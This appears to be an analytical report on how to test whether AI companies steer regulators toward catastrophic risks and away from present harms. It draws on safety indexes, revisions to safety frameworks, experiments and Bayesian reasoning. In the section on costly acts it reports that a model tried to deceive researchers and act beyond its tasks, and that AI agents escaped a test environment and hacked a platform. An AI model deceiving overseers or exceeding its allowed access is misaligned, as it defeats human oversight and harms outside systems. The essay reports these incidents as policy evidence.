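For the institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. They gave letter grades in six areas, including "current harms" and "existential safety", which means preparedness for extreme risks from future AI. Anthropic got a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. OpenAI got a C and a D+, Google DeepMind a C and a D, and Meta a D− and an F. No company did better on existential safety than on current harms.

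This again suggests that companies neglect even the danger they stress, but the two grades measure different things. The current harms grade depends heavily on standard tests of how models behave, and the Future of Life Institute admits that these tests miss suicides, dependence on chatbots and environmental costs. The existential safety grade measures how far companies are from having a plan for controlling superhuman AI, which nobody has. The institute also has a stake in the subject because it campaigns for restraint in AI development. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized in 2025.

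### Revisions to safety frameworks

An investigator can compare two versions of a framework and record whether each change made a promise firmer or looser. They can also note whether the company explained the change and whether it was about to release a model.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and, for two of them, compared earlier and later versions. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats. The August version dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that the company "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework removed the number.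 It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed.

Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it had learned something or lost interest. Revisions can also loosen a framework in one respect while broadening it in another. Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer in the same period that it extended its framework to large-scale manipulation, which is closer to present harms than most of the risks such frameworks cover.

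METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 removed the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues treat that explanation as a model for others. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

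These companies loosened promises about the risks they stress most. Perhaps they never meant the promises, or perhaps competition made them too hard to keep. What a company later asks of legislators can help show which. If competition is the problem, a law that binds every developer would solve it, so a company that loosens its own promise and supports such a law is behaving consistently. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored promised that if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because rivals lacked them, it would "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

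A revised document may not reflect a change in practice. A company might tighten its internal rules while simplifying what it publishes, or leave a strict document in place and ignore it.

### What companies' safety research is about

Budgets and staff numbers would show a company's priorities best, but companies rarely publish either broken down by risk. Research papers are a rough substitute. In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on testing and aligning models before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined.

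That fits the accusation that companies neglect present harms, but the alignment methods that might keep a powerful AI under control also make today's chatbots follow instructions, which customers pay for. A company could have concentrated on alignment research for commercial reasons, without considering regulators.

The result also depends on what counts as safety research. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no credit for safety research because its work was on fairness. The Future of Life Institute counts only research relevant to extreme risks. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Using a definition like these to show that companies' safety research ignores discrimination assumes the conclusion. A better method is to collect all of a company's papers on harm from AI and code them with the same risk categories used for its pledges.

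### Costly acts

Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that someone insincere would not find worthwhile. Canceling a profitable product can be one, but publishing a statement of principles usually is not. To judge how strong a signal is, an investigator has to ask what the company gave up and whether it had other reasons to act.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product in October. In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026,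 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Canceling the model is good evidence that OpenAI takes loss of control seriously enough to change its plans. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released a successor to the canceled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the cancellation set it back only weeks. It also confirmed the cancellation the day before it signed the White House accord, when a display of caution was especially useful, though the timing may be a coincidence.

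OpenAI had already slowed down twice that summer. Seetharaman reported on September 1 that the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had hacking abilities at the "critical" level, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

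The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting development of a model at the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level and that the company had strengthened its protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses could use the model at first, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. This looks like at least partial compliance, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped all the work its framework required it to.

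#### Acts on other risks

Companies have also given up planned products over risks that their safety frameworks leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved plans for an erotic chatbot. Business Today (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that employees and investors had worried about emotional dependence and exposing minors to explicit content. The investors' concern makes this weaker evidence that OpenAI acted on principle, but the decision still counts against the idea that it ignores present harms altogether.

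Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But a company that refuses some uses may still be unable to supervise the others. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the model.

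#### Access for outside evaluators

A company that lets outsiders examine its internal data risks having them publish something unwelcome. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, that also publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

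The first results came in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

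Anthropic's policy covers the danger of AI that automates AI research. A company trying to frighten regulators would have had reason to exaggerate the acceleration, so the August report counts against David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering. But the report was also a failure of conduct on a risk the company stresses, because outsiders relied on it to judge how close the danger was. A few days after METR's findings, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

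### Combining emphasis, lobbying and conduct

The table below lists combinations of what a company says about a risk, what it asks of legislators, and what it does. The last column shows where the record has no clear example.

| Emphasis on the risk | Position on binding rules | Conduct | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Supports | Acts on it | Sincere concern, though the company may still gain | Anthropic on catastrophic risks in 2025: had a safety framework and endorsed SB 53 |
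| High | Supports | Neglects it or retreats | Wants rules that bind rivals too, or wants credit for supporting them | Anthropic in 2026 comes closest: dropped its promise to pause while funding a group that favors regulation |
| High | Opposes | Acts on it | Prefers to regulate itself; possible forestalling | OpenAI: opposed SB 1047 in 2024, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 |
| High | Opposes | Neglects it or retreats | Emphasis is probably strategic | Google comes closest: asked Congress to override state laws on advanced models in March 2025, loosened parts of its framework that September |
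| Low | Supports | Acts on it | No sign of steering away from the risk | None clear |
| Low | Supports | Neglects it | Waiting for a law, or backing one it expects to fail | None clear |
| Low | Opposes | Acts on it | Manages the risk but wants no outside rules | None clear |
| Low | Opposes | Neglects it | What an accusation of steering away from the risk predicts | Meta on bias comes closest |

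Some examples combine events that are years apart, and a company's views may have changed in between. OpenAI's opposition to one California bill in 2024 doesn't show what it wanted from legislators when it shelved a model in 2026. An investigator who has enough evidence should fill in a separate table for each year.

A claim of steering involves two risks, so it also needs an entry on each for the same company. Meta's safety framework and the 2026 accord omit bias, and the company reportedly wants to override state AI laws, some of which cover bias. Wang and colleagues found no adequate discussion of bias in Meta's reports on its main model, though that evidence ends in 2024. On catastrophic risks, Meta published a framework and says it has largely carried it out, but it objected to SB 1047. Meta therefore resisted binding rules on both risks, which looks more like a general dislike of regulation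 than an attempt to steer regulators toward one risk and away from the other.

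## Testing whether regulators' attention moved

A company can stress one risk for years and benefit from doing so without influencing officials, who may have settled their priorities long before. The remaining questions are whether the officials' agenda changed and how much of that change the company caused.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues assess the accusation that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms. One premise of that accusation is that such talk leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. They test premises by asking whether the claimed pattern exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. For instance, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year while people were debating extinction, but the paper found no evidence that the debate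 caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT could explain both. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but a critic of AI companies could use the same questions just as well.

### Measuring an agenda

Regulators rarely publish a candid ranking of their priorities, so an investigator has to infer one from what they do.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
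|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Sessions and witnesses on each risk | Legislators hold some hearings mainly for publicity |
| Consultations | Requests for comment, and the questions in them | One broad request can cover every risk |
| Budgets | Money and staff for each risk | Agencies seldom publish a breakdown, and budgets change slowly |
| Mandates | Duties that a law or order gives an agency | The agency may neglect a duty, or a new government may cancel it |
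| Enforcement | Investigations, fines and settlements | Cases often concern conduct from years earlier |
| Drafts | Provisions that appear or disappear between versions | Many drafts stay private |

The investigator gives each item a date and a risk label from the list used for the pledges. The best date is the one on which officials decided to act, because a report can take a year to appear. Enforcement dates are especially misleading. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, but the case was about a system the company had used between 2012 and 2020.

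Using several measures together is safer. If hearings on weapons multiply while budgets and drafts stay the same, legislators are talking more about weapons but may not have changed their plans.

In the 1990s the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began sorting congressional hearings held since the 1940s by subject. They found that attention to a subject often stays flat for years and then jumps, sometimes after a crisis. A jump in regulators' attention soon after a company's pledge therefore does not by itself suggest that the pledge caused it.

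### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

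The change of government in the United States explains the shift there much better than companies' pledges do. American companies made their main pledges under President Biden, whose 2023 order on AI dealt with discrimination as well as weapons. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal that order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, while the pledges remained in place. Still, both changes are what we would expect if companies drew regulators' attention toward weapons and away from bias, and the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

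Britain had no change of government that winter, but a month before the name change, ministers had put AI at the center of their plans for economic growth, and they presented the new name as part of those plans. Companies may have encouraged either government, but a critic would need separate evidence of that, such as letters or records of meetings.

The new names also show how counting words can mislead. A search for "AI safety" in official documents could suggest that both governments had lost interest in the subject, even though both institutes continued to test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

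### Comparing places with and without a pledge

If interest in a risk was falling everywhere, a drop in one regulator's attention to it after a pledge is weak evidence that the pledge caused the drop. One way to account for this is to compare the drop with the change at a similar regulator in a place where companies made no pledge. For example, an investigator could collect every document on AI that the two regulators issued in the year before the pledge and the year after it, then calculate how much the share concerning labor risks, such as automated firing, changed at each.

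| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where companies made a pledge | 12% | 6% | −6 points |
| Where they made none | 11% | 8% | −3 points |

Whatever caused the 3-point fall in the second location, such as a strong job market, probably affected the first location too. Subtracting those 3 points from the first location's 6-point fall leaves 3 points, for which the pledge is one possible explanation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

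The subtraction works only if the two shares would have fallen by the same amount without the pledge. Trends from earlier years can help test this. If the first regulator's share had already been falling by 2 points a year while the second's held steady, about 2 of the 3 points left after the subtraction would probably have been lost even without the pledge.

The 3 points could also be due to chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 200 documents, the margin of error is about 8 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take around 1,400 documents for each percentage, and few regulators publish that many about AI in a year.

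A subject's share of a regulator's documents can also fall while the number of documents on it rises. If the first regulator issued 100 documents before the pledge and 300 after it, its documents on labor rose from 12 to 18, but their share halved because the number on other subjects grew faster. Before claiming that the pledge steered the regulator, the investigator should check that this faster growth was in documents on the risk the company had stressed.

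Good comparisons are rare for AI because companies announce their pledges worldwide. Officials in the comparison jurisdiction may have read the pledge too, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Governments that seek pledges also differ from those that don't, because they may already be worried about the risks, as American officials were in 2023.

### Looking for a company's words in the law

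Text reuse occurs when one document's wording appears in another. Software can find it by breaking both documents into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and listing the runs they share. The investigator then discards any that also appear in older laws, since lawyers reuse standard phrases, and checks which document came first. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared lobbyists' papers with proposed amendments to the European Union's data protection law. It found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from companies and trade groups, including Amazon and eBay.

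Copying is good evidence that a text reached the people who wrote the law, but they may have had their own reasons for using it. When Scott Wiener defended California's SB 1047, he said the bill only held large developers to what they had already promised. A legislator who copies a company's promise in order to enforce it is hardly under the company's influence. The company and the legislature may also have both copied from a third document, such as a government's technical standard.

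The method misses paraphrases unless the software compares meanings as well as words. It also can't detect omissions, which is a more serious problem for a claim of steering. If legislators never write a clause on automated firing, there is no text to compare.

### Checking who got what they asked for

Preference attainment measures a group's influence by how close the final rule came to what the group wanted. The investigator lists each group's requests before the decision, then scores the final text against them. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at federal agencies, uses this method on a large scale. It sorts commenters into coalitions with software and hand-codes a random sample of rules to see whether each coalition got what it wanted.

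California's AB 2013, a law on AI training data, is a good case for this test because legislative committees published analyses as the bill progressed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed. It was introduced in January 2024, and early amendments widened it, for example by requiring developers to disclose whether their data included personal information. Opponents then objected that the bill was technically impractical, used vague terms and endangered trade secrets.

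Legislators responded by narrowing the definition of AI and asking for "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description". They later let developers give a general range for the amount of data and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. Finally, they limited the bill to the original developers of generative AI systems, which produce things like text and images. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to evaluate workers and job applicants. Much of the software that scores or ranks people isn't generative, so the law probably doesn't cover it.

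The opponents wanted a narrower definition of AI and more protection for trade secrets, and they largely got both. They failed to limit the standard to high-risk systems or to stop the bill. They achieved two of their four goals, or 50 percent. If we leave out stopping the bill, because opponents who ask for amendments may be willing to accept a law, the score rises to 67 percent. xAI sued to block the law, so at least one company did not consider the result a victory.

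The score also depends on how groups bargain. A company that expects a compromise may ask for more than it wants, and its score will then understate its influence. The method covers only requests about a bill that legislators are already considering, so a company that had kept training data off the agenda would have no score.

Even a perfect score would not establish the cause. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. In his 2013 chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter requires anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Officials may agree with an industry because it is right. For instance, a small company that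 adapts someone else's model may have no way of knowing what data went into it, which is a sensible reason to make only the original developer responsible.

#### What agencies do with comments

*When Will They Listen?* examines federal rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when the comment was about substance. Counting every change as a success would therefore exaggerate commenters' influence over policy.

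Counting how often an agency mentions a company's comment would be a worse measure. Tran and colleagues summarize a study in which Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

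Comments can still influence rules. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, and in a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But an agency usually asks for comments after it has chosen the problem and drafted a solution. Studies of those comments can show who influenced the wording of a rule, but not who put its subject on the agenda or kept another subject off it.

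### Reconstructing a single decision

Process tracing means using documents and interviews to reconstruct, step by step, how a decision was made. Suppose a critic believes that a company's pledge on weapons pushed the automated firing of workers off a legislature's agenda. The critic might try to show that committee staff were planning a hearing on automated firing, that the company then briefed the chair about its pledge, and that the chair asked for a hearing on weapons instead.

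This account is wrong if staff dropped the hearing on firing before the briefing, because the briefing then can't be the reason. An email in which the chair says that the company's pledge made weapons seem more pressing would come close to proving the account. Most of what investigators find is weaker evidence, such as a diary entry for the chair's meeting with the company, which would be there whether or not the meeting had any effect.

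The amendments to AB 2013 addressed objections that opponents had already raised, which is consistent with influence. The committee analyses indicate which arguments legislators heard, but not who proposed the new wording or whether some legislators already shared the concerns. Staff who worked on the bill could probably answer both questions. Even if they credited the opponents, that would be evidence of open lobbying rather than steering.

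Of the four tests, only process tracing can follow a subject that officials considered and then dropped, so it is the most useful for studying the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described. It is also slow and depends on access. Participants may misremember events or make themselves look better, and a company's lobbyists have a professional reason to exaggerate their influence. The result covers only one decision, so a critic who learns why one hearing was canceled still knows little about other decisions.

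### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who hears what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

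One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the reading material would vary in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

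The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings. Asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would probably look significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
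| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the other three rows would be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), so it deserves some attention. The drop did not recur in Study 3, even though that study had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category. The published figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for Study 3, which makes a drop as large as Study 2's unlikely.

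In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about regulators. A survey participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but an agency that assigns its only two AI specialists to bioweapons has nobody left to examine hiring software. The participants also read headlines once and answered questions soon afterward, whereas officials may hear from the same company for months, and the company may offer them a remedy along with the warning.

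Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise point out that the result does not show what happens to institutional agendas and regulators' attention. The result does make it less plausible that a company steers legislators by first changing what voters worry about, because we would then expect voters' concern about immediate harms to fall.

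### Do voluntary measures weaken demand for laws?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) comes closer to studying regulators, because its experiments tested how government officials, as well as voters and activists, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs.

Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra gives the example of circuit breakers, which halt trading on stock markets and may keep a government from imposing a tax.

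If AI works the same way, pledges that cover a whole industry should do the most to forestall a law. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord of September 2026, so it should do less to forestall one than a pledge the whole industry had signed. The results also suggest that a pledge on weapons would weaken officials' demand for a law on weapons. Malhotra and colleagues did not test whether a pledge on one problem makes officials neglect another.

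The result may not carry over to AI. People have decades of experience with pollution laws and some idea of what a strict one looks like, but many officials have never dealt with a law on advanced AI. Officials answering a survey also don't hear from campaigners, who might otherwise point out what the companies left out. To test steering directly, researchers could have half of a group of officials read a company's pledge on weapons, then ask the whole group to divide 100 hours of staff time among several AI risks. If those who read the pledge gave fewer hours to discrimination than the others did, the pledge would have changed their stated priorities.

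### What happened after the warnings of 2023

At the end of 2023, an AI governance researcher checked whether attention to present harms had fallen since that spring, when the heads of several AI companies signed the statement on extinction. He acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

American policy showed little sign of a fall in attention. President Biden's order on AI, which came out that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. The British government's AI summit in November fits the accusation better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers had said beforehand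 that they thought other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses.

Funding for groups that work on present harms did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. In November ten foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on such work. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these funding decisions may predate the warnings.

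The researcher also looked at Google searches from January 2022 onward. For most topics connected with present harms, he found no clear link with searches about existential risk. Copyright was an exception. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. The model made the unlikely assumption that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, and he considered the results weak evidence.

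Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who had once accepted the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions of advocates that influence policy had been distracted. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's order.

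This evidence is now dated. The check covered less than a year, and Trump has since repealed the order that was its best evidence. The check also covered warnings in general, many of which came from scientists and campaigners with no company to protect, so even a clear drop in attention to present harms would not have shown how much of the drop the companies caused.

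## Weighing steering against innocent explanations

When officials lose interest in discrimination soon after companies pledge to guard against weapons, steering is only one possible cause. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares such cases to a murder inquiry. If a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was killed, the police would want to question the son, but the argument alone would not be enough to convict him. An investigator needs evidence that would be likely if the companies had steered officials and unlikely otherwise.

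If a company's leaders sincerely believe in the danger they stress, they did not set out to mislead anyone, but they may still have steered officials. Another innocent explanation is that officials chose the subject before the company said anything, in which case the company did not steer them.

### What each explanation predicts

People at the company may believe that the risks they stress are the worst ones. In that case, we would expect them to have said so before they had a product to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. We would also expect people with nothing to gain to share the concern. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives, and that Geoffrey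 Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that year to speak freely.

If a company is steering regulators, the risks it emphasizes are more likely to change with its audience or with the bills under discussion. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Two years later, under an administration that opposed such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The change is some evidence of strategy, but he may have still feared the same dangers and changed his mind about the remedy.

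Companies may also emphasize certain risks because they have the expertise to measure them. A developer can test whether a model gives out instructions for making a pathogen, but has no comparable test for whether the model will put translators out of work. If expertise explains the emphasis, companies should also talk about measurable harms that are inconvenient to them. Bias is a useful check because researchers have had standard tests for it for years. Yet none of the four safety frameworks compared earlier has a threshold for bias, so expertise explains companies' silence on jobs better than their silence on bias.

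Expert advice can also be both useful and self-serving. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave legislators helpful information mixed with points that suited the company. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarize political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of complex industries may seem to favor companies simply because they need information from them. He argues that the public is sometimes still better off than if regulators banned the activity or ignored it.

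If governments choose the scope of pledges, the same companies should make broader pledges when a government asks for them. They did name bias and privacy in the 2023 White House commitments, then omitted both in Seoul, where the hosts had invited them to discuss severe risks. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* contrasts the range of harms in President Biden's October 2023 order with the British prime minister's emphasis on existential risk that autumn. Both governments dealt with largely the same companies, which suggests that each had its own priorities.

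Swoboda and colleagues defend the British choice by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss because international meetings deal with global problems. The comparison works less well for fraud and discrimination, which can spread to every country where a company sells its product. To show steering despite this explanation, a critic would need evidence that a company helped choose the scope, such as an early draft of the invitation with the company's comments.

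Companies may leave out a risk because existing law already covers it, as it does discrimination in hiring. If so, the risks they omit should be the ones the law covers. But the pledges contain almost nothing about job losses, even though American law does not limit how many workers a company may replace with AI. A law may also offer little protection if it isn't enforced. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that technology companies had sometimes broken long-standing rules for ten years because enforcers lacked the understanding and capacity to apply them, and gave the example of racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. A company that relies on existing law to explain an omission should not object to officials enforcing that law.

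Legal caution would lead a company's lawyers to strike out any sentence that someone suing the company could quote. We would then expect the company to avoid the subjects of current lawsuits in all its public documents and to be franker in confidential briefings. Consistent with this, the joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 do not mention copyright, over which authors and publishers were suing several of the signatories. But a cautious lawyer would presumably also object to a chief executive saying that the company's technology might cause human extinction. Legal caution can explain both the silence about copyright and the statements about extinction only if the lawyers worry much less about harms that haven't happened yet.

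Campaigners and their funders may have turned officials' attention to certain risks without help from companies. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices. If those advisers warned legislators about catastrophic risks, the legislators would have heard about them without any company pledge. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so an investigator could not treat the foundation as wholly separate from the industry.

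People who want officials to work on present harms can also have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose economic interests AI threatens. If legislators shift their attention from weapons to copyright after publishers lobby them, the same tests should apply to the publishers.

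Finally, a company may dislike regulation of any kind, in which case it would play down both the risks that critics say it exaggerates and those they say it hides. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes large technology companies and investors doing this, including a venture capitalist whose manifesto groups "existential risk" with "tech ethics". Meta, for example, resisted binding rules on both kinds of risk.

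### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many American states once closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used this alliance to explain why costly regulations survive. He had reviewed proposed rules for the federal government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that industry representatives didn't always oppose the expensive ones, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

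Yandle later applied the theory to Altman's 2023 testimony, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman made a moral appeal for licensing, but OpenAI also stood to gain if it helped set standards for everyone else. Yandle wrote that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" An AI executive could be both bootlegger and Baptist, who were different people in Yandle's original example.

Such alliances do not require a conspiracy, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that they "need not be cynical". One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already sincerely hold views that suit the companies, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Another said that self-interested companies may co-opt the positions of those that genuinely support regulation, perhaps without meaning to.

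Allies who support the same rule often disagree about its details, so an investigator should compare the amendments each requests. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe would want an AI licensing law to let the regulator refuse a license to the largest developers. A company looking for an advantage might prefer an exemption for models already on the market and an application process that small rivals can't afford. If the company asks for the same strict terms as the campaigners, its motives matter less, because the public gets much the same law either way.

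Investigators can also consider mixtures of belief and self-interest. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, discuss presidents who broke their promises to protect domestic industries, either to serve voters or to enrich themselves. They suggest five hypotheses, ranging from predominantly one motive, through an equal mix, to predominantly the other. They admit that the line between "mostly" and "predominantly" is hard to draw exactly. Five options are still better than two for a company whose founders feared AI before they profited from it, because both motives may be present.

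### Combining the evidence

Most evidence of steering is weak, so an investigator needs a way to add it up. Fairfield and Charman use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a finding would be if the company had steered officials than if a particular rival explanation were true. A ratio of 1 means the finding is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for either explanation. A ratio below 1 counts against steering.

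How strongly evidence supports steering depends on which alternative explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman imagine that the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, who would have had no way to get it. It is much weaker evidence if the alternative is the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a pledge that omits bias may be some evidence of steering if the alternative is that the company chose its topics by how well it could measure them, but it is almost no evidence if the alternative is that a government chose them.

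Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 percent probability, that a company steered officials instead of speaking from sincere belief. The investigator then finds that the company's pledges give weapons far more than their baseline share. If 60 percent of steering companies and 30 percent of sincere ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is 2. The investigator also learns that the company announced its pledge just before a vote on another risk. If 60 percent of steering companies and 50 percent of sincere ones would do this, the ratio is 1.2.

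> 1/3 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.8, and 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

After two findings that point to steering, the company is still slightly more likely to have been sincere. Suppose that, instead of these findings, the investigator has an internal memo in which executives plan to use the pledge to draw legislators away from the other risk. If investigators would find such a memo at 10 percent of steering companies and 0.5 percent of sincere ones, the likelihood ratio is 20.

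> 1/3 × 20 ≈ 6.7, and 6.7 / (1 + 6.7) ≈ 87%

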